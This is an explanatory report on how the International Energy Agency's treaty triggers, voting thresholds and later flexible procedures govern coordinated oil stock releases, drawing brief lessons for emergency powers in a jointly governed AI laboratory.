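# Emergency Triggers and Board Decisions in the IEA's Oil Stock Releases, and What They Suggest for a Joint AI Laboratory

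## What is the International Energy Agency, and what can its members release?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 32 member countries, most of them industrial economies that import oil. Governments founded it in 1974, after Arab producers cut their output, so that importing countries could respond together to future supply losses. Members do this mainly by releasing oil from emergency stocks. A coordinated emergency response is called a "collective action", and the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six, the latest and largest in March 2026. Under the founding treaty, a supply loss of 7 per cent triggers emergency measures unless governments vote to stop them, but all six collective actions used more flexible procedures.

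### The crisis of 1973-74

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, a group of Arab producers began to cut oil production from about 20.8 million barrels a day (mb/d) to about 15.8 mb/d. They also placed an embargo on several countries, including the United States, the Netherlands and Denmark, to press them to change their policy towards Israel. The reference price of a barrel rose from $2.59 to $11.65 by 1 January 1974. These figures come from the IEA's official history (1994), an insider's account by a former chief legal counsel of the agency.

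Embargoes in 1956 and 1967 had failed because, according to Paterson and Fleming's *The International Energy Agency* (2021), other producers, notably the United States, could pump more to replace the oil that particular countries were missing. But in 1973 the embargoing producers reduced the total supply, and little spare capacity remained elsewhere.

The industrial countries had an oil-sharing plan through their main economic organisation, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but it covered only the European members. Ships and aircraft would get their fuel in full. Of the remaining oil, 90 per cent would go to countries in proportion to their normal consumption, and a committee would distribute the other 10 per cent to hardship cases. The plan could take effect only if the OECD Council approved it unanimously. Each of the 24 members had one vote and could block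 the decision by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

No government formally proposed starting the plan, since agreement was clearly impossible. For the same reason, an advisory body of fifteen oil companies that existed for such emergencies never met. European stocks equaled about 70 days of consumption, below the recommended 90, and governments did not coordinate their use. Countries and oil companies mostly managed on their own as best they could.

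The voting rule was only part of the problem. In 1975 remarks quoted in the IEA history, Ulf Lantzke, the agency's first Executive Director, said that governments had trusted the market to adjust and that some may have worried about offending the exporters, but he regarded lack of information as "the really decisive element". If he was right, majority voting alone would not have saved the plan, because governments would still have been voting without knowing how much oil was missing and where.

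The new agency's design dealt with both problems. Members must send it regular data on oil companies, supplies and stocks. The planners also wanted a sharing system that an international staff would activate based on a technical assessment of the shortfall, without a prior unanimous decision, though governments would keep a political safeguard. The official history calls this a "fail-safe" mechanism.

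US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed joint action in December 1973, and a conference followed in Washington in February 1974. France attended but stayed out of the later negotiations. Its position mattered because the founders wanted to house the agency within the OECD, which already had offices and staff, and this required the consent of the OECD Council, where every member had a veto. France, Finland and Greece abstained, and the Council established the IEA as an autonomous body on 15 November 1974. Three days later, sixteen countries signed its treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program.

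France, Finland and Greece have since joined. In February 2026 ministers invited Colombia to become the 33rd member (IEA, 2026), but in mid-October the IEA's website still listed it among six countries in the process of joining. China and India are only "association countries". During a disruption the agency can ask whether they will put oil on the market, or at least avoid stockpiling it, but they have no duty to take part.

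### Who does what in an emergency

The Governing Board decides whether the members will act together and on what scale. It consists of ministers or, at most meetings, senior officials of the member governments. The Secretariat, the IEA's international staff, estimates the loss of supply, compares it with commercial stocks and spare production capacity, and may recommend a collective action. Under the treaty, it also makes the "finding", the formal determination that a loss has reached a treaty threshold or can be expected to reach it. The board appoints the Executive Director, currently Fatih Birol, who heads the Secretariat, directs it in making the finding, and consults the governments.

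The Standing Group on Emergency Questions, a committee of government representatives, reviews each country's oil stocks and its plans for reducing demand, and prepares proposals for the board. Oil company experts on the Industry Advisory Board advise the Secretariat on the state of supply and the practical side of moving oil.

### The 90-day duty

Each member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, calculated from its daily average in the previous calendar year. The minimum was originally 60 days, but the board raised it in the agency's early years.

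Italian law, for example, requires about 76 million barrels, based on imports in 2024, according to The Financial Express' *How much oil do G7 countries hold in emergency reserves*. Since the requirement covers 90 days, that implies net imports of 76 ÷ 90, or about 0.84 million barrels a day. The IEA deducts 10 per cent for oil that is unavailable in practice, such as the layer at the bottom of a tank, so Italy needs about 76 ÷ 0.9, or 84 million barrels, to get credit for 76 million. That is 100 days of imports. (The full method also converts refined products into crude oil and leaves out some naphtha, a raw material for chemicals, so the real figures differ a little.) In March 2026 Italy offered 10 million barrels to the collective action, or roughly 12 days of its imports. A release of that size would have taken a country that held only the minimum from 90 days to about 78.

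A country can meet part of its 90-day duty with stocks that companies keep for their ordinary business. How much oil it could put on the market in a crisis therefore depends on its mix of three kinds of stocks.

Government stocks belong to the state, which usually pays for them from its budget and keeps them only for emergencies. The United States, New Zealand and the Czech Republic rely on these alone. Agency stocks are held by a separate body, which the government sponsors in some countries and industry created in others. Germany, Belgium and Ireland use this model. Obligated industry stocks are those the government requires importers, refiners or wholesalers to keep, with a minimum set in proportion to their share of imports or sales. The United Kingdom, Sweden and Australia use this model. Twelve countries, including Japan and France, combine two of the three models.

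A member can count oil stored abroad towards its obligation. Two governments can agree that one will store oil on the other's territory, with guaranteed access to it in a crisis. A company or agency that is short of oil can also buy a "ticket", which means it pays another holder to reserve a quantity of oil, typically for three months. The buyer may purchase that oil in a crisis, and the seller cannot count the same barrels towards its own obligation. In July 2025 about 15 per cent of British stocks were either oil in Britain that covered other countries' requirements or oil held abroad under tickets.

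The 90-day rule sets no minimum for net exporters. The IEA names Canada, Mexico and Norway, but Gaudiaut (2026), in *How long would countries' oil stocks last?*, points out that the United States has become a net exporter too. Under the IEA's formula, its obligation would then be zero. Yet the United States promised 172 million of the 426 million barrels in the national contributions that the IEA (2026) listed in March. If its obligation is zero, about 40 per cent of the largest release in the agency's history came from a reserve that the rule no longer requires the country to keep.

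### How much there is, and who can release it

On 9 March 2026, two days before the members agreed on that release, Birol said they held over 1.2 billion barrels in public emergency stocks and that industry held another 600 million under government obligation, according to Dawn's *IEA members hold 1.2 billion barrels of emergency oil stocks* (2026). By 7 October, the members had released about 325 million barrels and public stocks had fallen to around 1.1 billion, including more than 200 million of diesel, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026). Public stocks fell by much less than 325 million barrels partly because the collective action also draws on industry stocks and extra production.

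The stockpile is still falling. In mid-October the board expected about 100 million more barrels to follow, according to its statement in Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). On 13 November about 71 million barrels were still to be released, with withdrawals due to run until February, according to Al Bayan's *وكالة الطاقة الدولية* (2026).

The IEA owns none of this oil. Government stocks belong to the state, and agency stocks and obligated industry stocks can reach the market only when the national government authorises it. A collective action is therefore a set of national measures that governments take under a common plan, and these measures differ considerably. In the March list, Japan offered 54 million barrels from public stocks and about 26 million from industry. Britain's 14 million barrels came entirely from obligated industry stocks. The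 British government lowers the minimum that companies must hold, and they may then sell the difference. Canada, which has no stock duty, contributed 23.6 million barrels of additional production and no stocks.

The Executive Director also has no oil to release. When the director "activates" a measure, the director is notifying governments that it is time to do what they have promised.

### Four ways to start emergency measures

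An organisation of governments can start emergency measures in several ways, and four of them matter for comparing the IEA with an AI laboratory.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the measures | What starts them | If the board does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default activation | Governments, in advance, in a treaty or standing rule | A finding that a threshold has been reached | The measures take effect |
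| Fresh board decision | The board, during the emergency | The board's decision | Nothing happens |
| Delegated activation | The board, in a plan it approves in advance | A decision by the head of the organisation | The head may still start the plan |
| Unilateral emergency power | The head of the organisation | The head's order | The order stands |

The IEA has experience of all but the last. The treaty uses default activation. In 1984 the board added a flexible procedure, the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM), which requires governments to make a new decision each time. In January 1991, just before the Gulf War, the board delegated activation by approving a plan and leaving the starting date to the Executive Director. No Executive Director has had the power to choose emergency measures and order members to carry them out.

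These arrangements are less distinct than they look in a table. A threshold leaves whoever makes the finding some room for judgement if expected losses can count as well as actual ones. Delegated activation depends on how specific the plan is. A board that approved a plan to "take all necessary steps" would in effect have handed over a unilateral emergency power.

They also fail in different ways. When every response requires a fresh decision, governments may be unable to agree on one, as happened in the OECD in 1973. A default rule removes that obstacle, but its threshold may be too high to catch a real emergency or low enough for a false one to trigger it. Delegation works for emergencies that the people who wrote the plan foresaw. A head with unilateral power can also respond to unforeseen ones, but may respond wrongly, or in their own interest, before anyone can object.

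The designers of a joint AI laboratory, which several states would own or govern together to develop the most advanced AI systems, would have to make the same choice. If someone were stealing a model, or a system were behaving dangerously, the laboratory might need to act before a board of governments could meet. But those governments may not want one official to be able to shut down or redirect a project they all depend on. The stakes would be higher than at the IEA in at least one respect, because the head of a laboratory could control the computers directly, without waiting for governments to carry out an order.

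## How does the 7 per cent trigger in the 1974 treaty work?

The Agreement on an International Energy Program defines an oil emergency as a loss of supply that is large in relation to normal consumption. If the Secretariat finds that a loss has reached a threshold, or is likely to, its finding triggers the treaty's Emergency Sharing System, under which members may have to cut their own oil use and share oil with each other. Governments then have about eight days to stop these measures, but they need a large majority to do so. The rules are in Articles 12 to 24. The newest consolidated text, Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), includes amendments up to 20 February 2022.

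### The thresholds

Under Article 13, the general trigger applies when the members as a group lose oil supplies equal to at least 7 per cent of their average daily consumption. Each member must then cut its own consumption by 7 per cent, and the members share the remaining oil. Under Article 14, if the group loses at least 12 per cent, the compulsory cut rises to 10 per cent. Both articles also apply to losses that are reasonably expected.

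A group that consumes 40 mb/d, producing 10 and importing 30, would reach the general trigger if it lost 2.8 mb/d (7 per cent of 40) and the higher threshold if it lost 4.8 mb/d. Its members would together have to reduce consumption by 2.8 mb/d in the first case and 4 mb/d in the second.

Because the trigger is a percentage of consumption, it is harder to reach for countries that produce much of their own oil. A loss of 2.8 mb/d is about 9 per cent of this group's imports. If the same group produced 30 mb/d and imported 10 mb/d, it would have to lose 28 per cent of its imports before the trigger applied.

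"Average consumption" is measured over a base period of four quarters. The period ends one quarter before the latest complete one, because governments need time to collect the data. For an emergency that began in May, the base period would be the previous calendar year. The base period then stays fixed until the emergency measures end. Otherwise the members' own demand cuts would gradually lower the baseline, and the loss would seem to shrink.

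The selective trigger, in Article 17, protects a single country when the group as a whole is still fairly well supplied. It applies when a loss of supply reduces that country's consumption by more than 7 per cent. The country must bear the first 7 per cent, and the other members make up the rest in proportion to their own consumption.

Suppose one member of the group consumes 2 mb/d and loses 0.5 mb/d. This is a quarter of its consumption but only 1.25 per cent of the group's, so the general trigger does not apply. The country absorbs 0.14 mb/d, which is 7 per cent of its consumption, and has a right to the other 0.36 mb/d. A member that accounts for half of the rest of the group's consumption would have to provide 0.18 mb/d. That member can find the oil however it likes, for example by drawing on stocks, and does not have to cut demand by any particular percentage. The same rule can protect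 a major region of a country if the region's oil market is poorly connected to the rest of the country's.

### How members cut demand and share oil

The treaty requires each government to have a programme for reducing demand ready at all times, but lets it choose the measures. The IEA's official history mentions lower speed limits, driving bans on alternate days, limits on heating and fuel rationing. It also says that the results are hard to check, especially in the short run. A publicity campaign, for example, may or may not persuade people to drive less, and members disagree on whether all the softer measures should count.

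For sharing, the central concept is a country's "supply right", the amount of oil that it may keep or receive from current supplies. The calculation has four steps:

1. Deduct the compulsory cut from each country's normal consumption. The result is its "permissible consumption".
2. Add up permissible consumption for the whole group and subtract the oil still available. The difference is the group's shortfall, which stocks have to cover.
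3. Divide the shortfall among the countries in proportion to the emergency stocks they must hold. Each share is a country's "drawdown obligation".
4. Subtract this obligation from the country's permissible consumption. What remains is its supply right.

A country with more oil than its supply right has an "allocation obligation" to give up the excess, and a country with less has an "allocation right" to receive the difference.

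Now suppose the group of 40 mb/d consists of two countries that consume 20 mb/d each. Country A produces half of its oil and imports half, while Country B imports everything. An exporter cuts its sales to B by 4 mb/d, and A's supply is unchanged. The group has lost 10 per cent of its supply, so the 7 per cent cut applies.

| mb/d | Country A | Country B | Group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal consumption | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
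| Own production | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Net imports after the loss | 10.0 | 16.0 | 26.0 |
| Oil available | 20.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 |
| Permissible consumption | 18.6 | 18.6 | 37.2 |
| Drawdown obligation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Supply right | 18.2 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Oil to give up or receive | gives up 1.8 | receives 1.8 | 0.0 |

B carries two thirds of the drawdown because it imports twice as much as A. Ninety days of imports come to 1,800 million barrels for B and 900 million for A. After A has given up 1.8 mb/d and both have drawn on their stocks, each can consume 18.6 mb/d. Without sharing or stocks, B would have had to cut its consumption by 20 per cent and A would not have had to cut at all. An exporter that wanted to punish B alone would hurt both equally, which removes much of the reason for a selective embargo like the one of 1973.

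Stocks play a smaller part in this system than in the IEA's later collective actions. If the loss is exactly 7 per cent, the demand cuts cover all of it and the formula requires no stock drawdown. The drawdown then grows with the loss. In the invented group, it reaches almost 2 mb/d just below the 12 per cent threshold, then falls to 0.8 mb/d at 12 per cent, when the compulsory demand cut increases.

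Despite its "drawdown obligation", the treaty does not specifically require members to release stocks, according to the history. The formula reduces a country's supply right as if the country had drawn its share. Likewise, if B fails to cut its consumption by 7 per cent, it receives no extra oil to make up for this, and if it has failed to keep enough stocks, it must manage with 17.8 mb/d. The treaty has no formal penalties, but a country that neglects its duties ends up with less oil than it needs.

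Article 16 also lets a country use any oil above its required minimum stocks instead of cutting demand. If A held 300 million barrels more than its 90-day minimum, it could avoid its entire cut of 1.4 mb/d for about seven months.

If the United States has no stock requirement because it is a net exporter, its share of the drawdown under the treaty's formula is also zero. It would still have to cut its consumption, but it would not have to release any oil from its reserve, even though it was the largest contributor to the March 2026 release.

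Oil companies would handle most of the oil transfers, in monthly cycles. The Secretariat would tell them which countries were owed oil and which owed it. Companies would first rearrange their own deliveries and then, if a gap remained, offer further deals at the Secretariat's request. The Executive Director would approve or reject these offers but could not order a shipment. If voluntary deals were still not enough, the Standing Group on Emergency Questions could make a binding decision requiring the governments concerned to instruct the companies. Under the rules the board adopted in 1994, the parties would negotiate the price, based on comparable commercial sales.

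### How the Secretariat calculates a loss

The Secretariat subtracts "disrupted supplies" from "normal supplies". If the difference is at least 7 per cent of normal supplies, the Secretariat should as a rule make a finding.

Normal supplies are easy to establish because they equal consumption in the base period, which the Secretariat takes from monthly statistical questionnaires completed by all OECD governments. The treaty requires governments to ensure that oil companies give them the information needed for their reports, and it requires the Secretariat to monitor supply and consumption continuously.

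Disrupted supplies are harder to measure. The best data come from two emergency questionnaires, one for oil companies and one for governments. If the responses are not yet available, the Secretariat has to estimate. The agency's 1994 Emergency Management Manual, as quoted in the IEA's history, describes a method that starts from the latest quarterly supply forecast before the emergency. The Secretariat estimates how much oil the world has lost, using information from governments, diplomats and the industry, and assumes that supplies to IEA members fall by the same percentage as world supply.

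Suppose forecasters expected a world supply of 100 mb/d, 40 of it for the group. A war then cuts off 10 mb/d, and the Secretariat thinks other producers can replace 3. The net loss is 7 per cent of world supply, and the group's share of it is 2.8 mb/d, exactly enough for the general trigger. If the Secretariat instead thinks other producers can replace 4 mb/d, the group's loss is 2.4 mb/d, or 6 per cent, and the trigger is not met. Whether every member has to cut its consumption may thus depend on a guess about spare capacity in countries that have little reason to disclose it.

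The forecast also matters because it reflects current conditions, while normal supplies are taken from the earlier base period. If consumption has been growing and the forecast for the group was 41 mb/d, a 7 per cent cut leaves 38.1 mb/d, which is only 4.7 per cent below the base period's 40, so the trigger does not apply. If consumption has been falling and the forecast was 39 mb/d, the same 7 per cent cut produces a measured loss of 9.3 per cent. Under this method, a group whose oil use is falling reaches the threshold more easily than one whose use is growing, even though the second may suffer more from the disruption.

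The history calls these estimates "reliable but not mechanical", though "not mechanical" is easier to defend than "reliable". The Secretariat also has to judge whether a loss that has not happened yet can reasonably be expected, and it must consult oil companies about the situation and appropriate measures. A loss above 7 per cent does not necessarily lead to a finding, because in 1980 the Executive Director listed causes, such as strikes, that the system was not meant to cover.

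### The clock

A finding starts a series of deadlines set by Article 19. The finding goes first to the Management Committee, which consists of senior officials from each member government. The committee checks the data and reports its members' views to the Governing Board, but only the board can stop the process. If the Secretariat reported a finding at noon on 1 March, the deadlines would be as follows.

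| Step | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Management Committee meets | 48 hours | 3 March |
| Committee reports to the board | 48 hours | 5 March |
| Board meets | 48 hours | 7 March |
| Board may stop or change the measures | 48 hours | 9 March |
| Members carry out the measures | 15 days | 24 March |

The four 48-hour steps take eight days, and the 15 days for implementation bring the total to 23. The IEA's official history gives 24 days but does not break the figure down. That count may include the day of the finding, which would make 24 March the twenty-fourth day.

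These are maximum times. The committee and the board could meet on the day of the finding, and the board can, by special majority, set a different deadline for implementation. According to the history, the full period is the worst case, and the Secretariat, companies and governments would probably start sharing oil informally before it ends.

The worst case may be longer, because the time limits run from the Secretariat's finding rather than from the loss of supply. Article 19 requires the Secretariat to make a finding when supplies have fallen far enough or can be expected to, but sets no deadline. If the Secretariat spent two weeks gathering data, members might not have to act until more than five weeks after the disruption began.

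### How many votes it takes to stop the measures

The board has 48 hours to decide, and the measures stand in full unless a special majority votes to reject them or to activate only part of them.

Each country has three general votes regardless of its size, and may have more based on its oil consumption. In the 2022 text on Likumi.lv, 30 countries share 190 votes, of which 90 are general and 100 are for consumption. The United States has 42 of the consumption votes, Japan 14, Germany 7 and France 6, while nine small consumers have none. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, gives the same figures in *Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma* (2022).

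To stop a group-wide activation, governments need 68 general votes and 60 per cent of the combined votes, which is 114. Each country has three general votes, so 22 countries have only 66, and it takes at least 23 of the 30 to reach 68. Any eight countries can therefore block a decision to stop the measures. The treaty requires fixed numbers of votes, not a share of those cast, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting to let the measures go ahead.

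A smaller group can do the same if its members consume enough oil. The United States, Japan, Italy and Canada have 77 combined votes, which leaves the other countries with 113, one too few to stop the measures. The United States cannot prevent this alone, because the other 29 countries have 145 combined votes. The European Union cannot stop the measures by itself, because its 20 member states in the table have only 60 general votes and 89 combined votes.

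Stopping measures for a single country under the selective trigger is harder still. It takes 81 general votes, or 27 of the 30 countries, and the votes for consumption do not count. The affected country therefore needs only three allies to keep the measures in place. The treaty does not explain the higher requirement, but an obvious reason is that when one country is short of oil, all the others have to give some up, so they all have an incentive to vote against helping it.

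If a loss meets several thresholds at once, the board must vote on each separately, starting with the 12 per cent threshold. Governments that think a 10 per cent cut in consumption is too harsh can reject it and still leave the 7 per cent cut in place. If several countries qualify under the selective trigger, the board must also vote on each country. Reversing a decision to stop an activation is easier than stopping it, because reversal takes only an ordinary majority, which is 60 per cent of all combined votes and half of the general votes cast.

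The number of votes needed to stop a group-wide activation has risen with the membership. Before Finland and France joined in the early 1990s, it was 45 of 60 general votes, according to the accession decisions reprinted in Tractatenblad. That was 15 of 20 countries, so six could keep the activation in force. When South Korea joined in 2002, the requirement became 57 of 75 votes, and seven countries could keep an activation in force. In the 2018 text it was 66 of 87 votes, or 22 of 29 countries, so it took eight.

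The 2022 table is slightly out of date because Latvia joined in November 2024. Verdragenbank's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the Dutch government's list, shows it as the 31st party. Earlier accessions each raised the number of general votes required in a group-wide vote by two or three. If Latvia's did the same, stopping the measures now takes 24 of the 31 countries, so eight can still prevent it.

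The IEA's count of 32 members includes Norway, which is not a party to the treaty but takes part under a separate agreement. According to the first volume of the IEA's history, Norway can vote only on matters in the treaty's later chapters, such as information and administration. The rules on activation are in Chapter IV, so Norway has no vote on whether to stop emergency measures.

The board has hardly ever counted votes. It looks for a consensus, and the chair announces a conclusion that stands if nobody objects seriously. The voting rules still matter, because a minority that knows it would lose a vote usually gives way. Under default activation this should favour the measures, since opponents with only 15 countries behind them would know that the measures would start whether they objected or not.

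### Other ways to start and end emergency measures

Under Article 21, any member country can ask the Secretariat to make a finding, as Sweden did in 1979. If the Secretariat has not done so within 72 hours, the country can call a meeting of the Management Committee, which must meet within another 48 hours. The committee reports within 48 hours if a member asks it to, and the board meets within 48 hours of the report. If every step takes the full time allowed, the board meets nine days after the country's request.

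If the Secretariat has made a finding, the measures start unless a special majority of the board opposes them, but without a finding they start only if an ordinary majority decides that the loss has reached a threshold. The United States, Japan, Italy and Canada could prevent such a decision, because the majority also needs 114 combined votes. After a finding, the same four countries could stop opponents from blocking the measures. Whether they, or any other group with 77 combined votes, could secure action or inaction would therefore depend on whether the Secretariat had made a finding.

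Article 22 covers emergencies that the founders did not foresee. The board can adopt any other appropriate measure at any time, but only by unanimity. One vote against blocks the measure, although abstentions do not count. The IEA's history suggests that the board could also use this article to skip the usual deadlines, so that sharing could begin on the first day of a crisis. This reading is generous, because the article refers to measures "not provided for in this Agreement", and the treaty does provide for sharing. But an objection seems unlikely if all governments agreed.

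In a long emergency, the Secretariat must make another finding when the group's accumulated drawdown obligations reach, or are about to reach, half of its required stocks. The Management Committee then has five days to propose further measures, such as deeper demand cuts, and the board has four days to meet and decide. In the two-country example, this point would come after about three years with a drawdown of 1.2 mb/d, and after about seven and a half months with a loss of 10 mb/d.

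At this stage, no new measures take effect automatically. The board needs a special majority to adopt them, so the eight countries that could have kept the original measures in place can now block deeper cuts. The founders seem to have been willing to fix the first response in advance but not the second, which would have to depend on how the crisis had developed.

Ending the measures works much like starting them. The Secretariat repeats its calculation every month, and the measures continue until it finds that the loss has fallen below the threshold or soon will. Any member can request such a finding. The committee and the board then have nine days in all to review it, and the measures end unless a special majority votes to keep them. Without such a finding, the board can end the measures only by a special majority. Eight countries can therefore block a vote to end the measures before the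 Secretariat makes its finding, or a vote to keep them afterwards.

### Why officials decide first

After the OECD's plan failed in 1973, the founders concluded that a secretariat should have what the first volume of the IEA's history calls "extraordinary and unprecedented powers". These would let it start the sharing system even when political pressure kept governments from acting.

The second volume argues that if governments decided whether an emergency existed, politics would influence the decision just when the system needed to be free of it. In the two-country example, Country A still has all its oil but must give up 1.8 mb/d once sharing begins. Its government therefore has strong reasons to question the figures, ask for more data or wait to see whether the exporter changes its mind. It may also worry that the exporter will cut it off next. Officials who work for all the members face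 less of this pressure.

Even so, the founders let governments overrule the officials' finding. Under compulsory sharing, a country can no longer decide alone how much oil it uses, and a 7 per cent cut in consumption affects almost everyone who drives, heats a home or runs a business. The figures could also be wrong, or a loss could cross the threshold just as the crisis was ending. To overrule a finding, however, 23 countries had to agree, whereas under the OECD plan a single country could block sharing.

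This arrangement deals well with delay by governments but less well with delay by the Secretariat. The history describes the staff as politically neutral, but its author was a former staff member, and the treaty makes the Executive Director responsible to the board. A director who expected a finding to anger important members could use the uncertainty in the estimates to avoid making one, without openly breaking any rule. The only remedy would then be Article 21, under which those who want action have to find the majority themselves.

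## Why was the trigger not used in 1979, and what replaced it?

The Iranian Revolution was the treaty's first test, less than five years after governments signed it. It more than doubled the price of oil, but the members as a group never lost the 7 per cent of their supply needed to set off the trigger. Sweden did lose more than 7 per cent and asked the other members to share oil with it, but too few agreed. By 1995 the Governing Board had built a more flexible system and decided to try it first, even in emergencies large enough to set off the treaty's trigger.

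### A shortage of about 5 per cent

After months of political and labour unrest, Iran's oil exports almost stopped in December 1978. In late February 1979, the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Selected Diplomatic Posts* estimated that the world market had lost 5 mb/d and that other producers had replaced all but about 2 mb/d.

The world outside the centrally planned economies consumed about 52 mb/d in 1978, according to the IEA's official history. The gross loss was therefore almost 10 per cent of consumption and the net loss about 4 per cent. If other producers had not raised their output, the general trigger might well have applied.

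The US government wanted the members to cut demand by 4 or 5 per cent. It did not think that stocks could fill the gap, because their owners would not want to release much, and a large release would leave too little for the next winter. Letting prices rise would mean inflation, a likely recession and probably a permanently higher price from OPEC, the exporters' organisation. US officials expected the strongest resistance from Germany and Japan. The German government preferred to let prices balance supply and demand, and could cope with the results better than most. The Japanese government said it could save oil only by taking it from industry, which would slow growth.

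On 1-2 March the board agreed that members would reduce their demand by about 2 mb/d, or 5 per cent of their consumption. (Seven per cent would have been about 2.8 mb/d.) The governments expressed their "firm political determination" to do this but accepted no legal duty. Each chose its own measures, and nobody divided the 2 mb/d among the countries, so nobody could prove that a government had fallen short.

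In May ministers admitted that they needed to strengthen the measures, and some delegations wanted mandatory ones. In October the board was still calling for more effort to reach the target by the end of the year. The United States had proposed the cut, but it subsidised imports of heating oil for a time in 1979. GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, pointed out this contradiction.

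Oil prices doubled during 1979, to between $25 and $30 a barrel. In December 1980 they reached about $40 on the spot market, where traders buy single cargoes for prompt delivery. According to GAO, the Iranian crisis raised prices by 160 per cent, although the shortage never reached the 7 per cent trigger.

Part of the explanation is that buyers were stockpiling oil. In May 1980 the board concluded that changes in stocks had played a significant part in the previous year's price rise. A company that buys a barrel to store it adds as much to demand as one that buys a barrel to refine it. But the treaty's calculation compares available supplies with past consumption, so it does not include the extra demand from panic buying.

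### Sweden's request

By March 1979 the Secretariat's own assessment showed that some members had each lost more than 7 per cent of their supply, but the Secretariat made no finding. In May Sweden formally asked for the selective trigger, the only such request in the agency's first twenty years.

The board considered the request right after a ministerial meeting on 21-22 May. Without a finding, Sweden needed a majority in favour of sharing but did not have one.

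The board instead asked the Secretariat to study the case further and consult oil companies. The Secretariat attributed Sweden's shortage to special conditions: a severe winter, technical problems that had reduced Soviet deliveries, other technical difficulties and Sweden's own price controls. In June Lantzke, the Executive Director, named several large oil companies that were willing to consider helping if the Swedish government asked. These conditions soon began to ease, and the request lapsed.

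The price controls mattered because a company that can sell a cargo for more elsewhere has little reason to send it to Sweden. According to GAO, the Secretariat decided that there was no real emergency and that the shortage would end if Sweden took certain steps at home, including raising its price ceilings. A good argument for this response is that a government could otherwise hold prices down and then claim other members' oil to cover the resulting shortage.

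But Sweden did not cause the cold winter or the Soviet technical fault, and the percentage set in Article 17 applies whatever the cause of the shortage. Sweden got some useful diplomacy, but not the oil to which the threshold seemed to entitle it.

### Lantzke's letter

The Swedish case left the members unsure about when the Secretariat had to make a finding, and the board asked for a paper on the procedure. Lantzke answered in a letter dated 2 June 1980, reprinted in the IEA's volume of principal documents.

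He argued that the system was meant for export cuts by producing countries, whether for economic or political reasons, and for interruptions caused by war, other hostile acts or major natural disasters. It was not meant for strikes, normal market fluctuations or ordinary operational problems in the industry. He also argued that the Secretariat should not make a finding if it expected supplies to recover soon.

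The treaty contains none of these exceptions. Lantzke relied partly on the negotiators' discussions in 1974 and partly on the word "sustain". The treaty applies when members sustain a loss, and he took this to mean enduring one for a prolonged period. According to a footnote to the letter, one delegation thought other readings were possible.

His practical argument was stronger. A test of the system had shown that sharing might take about three months to bring every country's supplies into balance, so a short disruption could end before sharing had worked. If the members stopped sharing early, some would be left with oil they did not want, and much of the cost of starting would have been wasted.

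This is sensible, but it requires officials to forecast how long a loss will last as well as measure its size. In the first weeks of a war or revolution, nobody knows whether exports will resume within three months. Excluding strikes is also awkward, because labour unrest had contributed to the Iranian losses that began the crisis. An official who wanted to avoid a finding could now cite the cause of a loss or its likely duration, as well as doubts about its size.

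Lantzke did accept one constraint. If the Secretariat decided not to make a finding, it had to tell the governments, so that a country in Sweden's position could take the matter to the board. The board later included the letter in its emergency manual, which made his interpretation the agency's standing guidance.

### Sharing without the trigger

The war between Iraq and Iran, which began in September 1980, removed about 4 mb/d from the market. This time oil stocks were high and consumption was low. In October, IEA members agreed to urge companies to draw on their stocks and avoid abnormal purchases on the spot market. Governments were to rely on political influence, and none had to change its laws.

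In December, ministers went further and aimed to cut members' demand on the world market by 2.2 mb/d in the first quarter of 1981, on top of the 2 mb/d that companies would normally draw from stocks in winter. Countries in particular difficulty might let their stocks fall below the 90-day minimum.

Ministers also adopted a procedure for helping individual countries. The Secretariat would compare each country's supplies with a theoretical share of the group's oil, based on the country's normal consumption and current needs. If a serious imbalance seemed likely to push up prices, the Executive Director would consult the governments and companies concerned and propose where the missing oil might come from. The procedure required no minimum loss of supply, and the director could act without a request. The governments promised their "full support" but kept the power to decide.

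GAO called this an informal sharing system and warned that it could replace the selective trigger. The US Departments of State and Energy objected to GAO's description of the December decisions. GAO seems to have been right, because the members explicitly wanted to keep countries out of situations that would justify using the trigger, according to the IEA's history.

Turkey's supply problem tested this approach almost at once. The country had little money, low stocks and a closed pipeline, and saw no way to solve the problem. The agency held consultations and looked for help, but the problem ended in January 1981, when more oil arrived by pipeline, before the members had to agree on a solution. Formal sharing might not have solved it anyway, because it would have given Turkey the right to buy oil at commercial prices but no money to pay for it.

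By January the worst was over, though it is hard to know how much the IEA helped. Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, whose 1982 study the history quotes, thought the companies would probably have drawn down their stocks without being asked, because business was slack, tanks were full and high interest rates made oil expensive to hold. They still thought governments had helped by not bidding against each other and by signalling that they might release the 90-day stocks.

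### The decisions of 1981, 1984 and 1995

Governments concluded from the 1979 crisis that an oil supply loss well below 7 per cent could do serious economic damage. Their discussions of what they called a "mini-crisis" or "creeping crisis" led to a decision on 10 December 1981, which requires the board to meet promptly if an assessment shows that a disruption might cause such damage. The board must then decide what action, "if any", is necessary. The decision lists possible measures, such as discouraging spot purchases, saving oil, switching to other fuels and using stocks, but does not oblige governments to take any of them.

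Over the next three years the Secretariat developed the case for using stocks. Released oil adds to supply immediately, and traders can see how much there is, which should reduce panic buying. The owner also pays most of the cost before the crisis, when buying and storing the oil. In 1979 the US government had doubted that owners would release their stocks, but by 1984 governments held considerably more oil themselves.

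The board adopted the CERM decision on 11 July 1984. It works as follows:

1. The chair of the board determines that a "significant net loss" of world oil supply exists or is imminent, and calls a meeting. There is no numerical threshold.
2. The board assesses the disruption, including its cause, its likely length and the state of the oil market.
3. Countries that can release stocks discuss how much oil the market needs, for how long and what each could provide. Each country's contribution is a national decision.
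4. The board adopts an overall plan. Every member must help in some way, but those that do not release stocks can take other steps, such as reducing demand.

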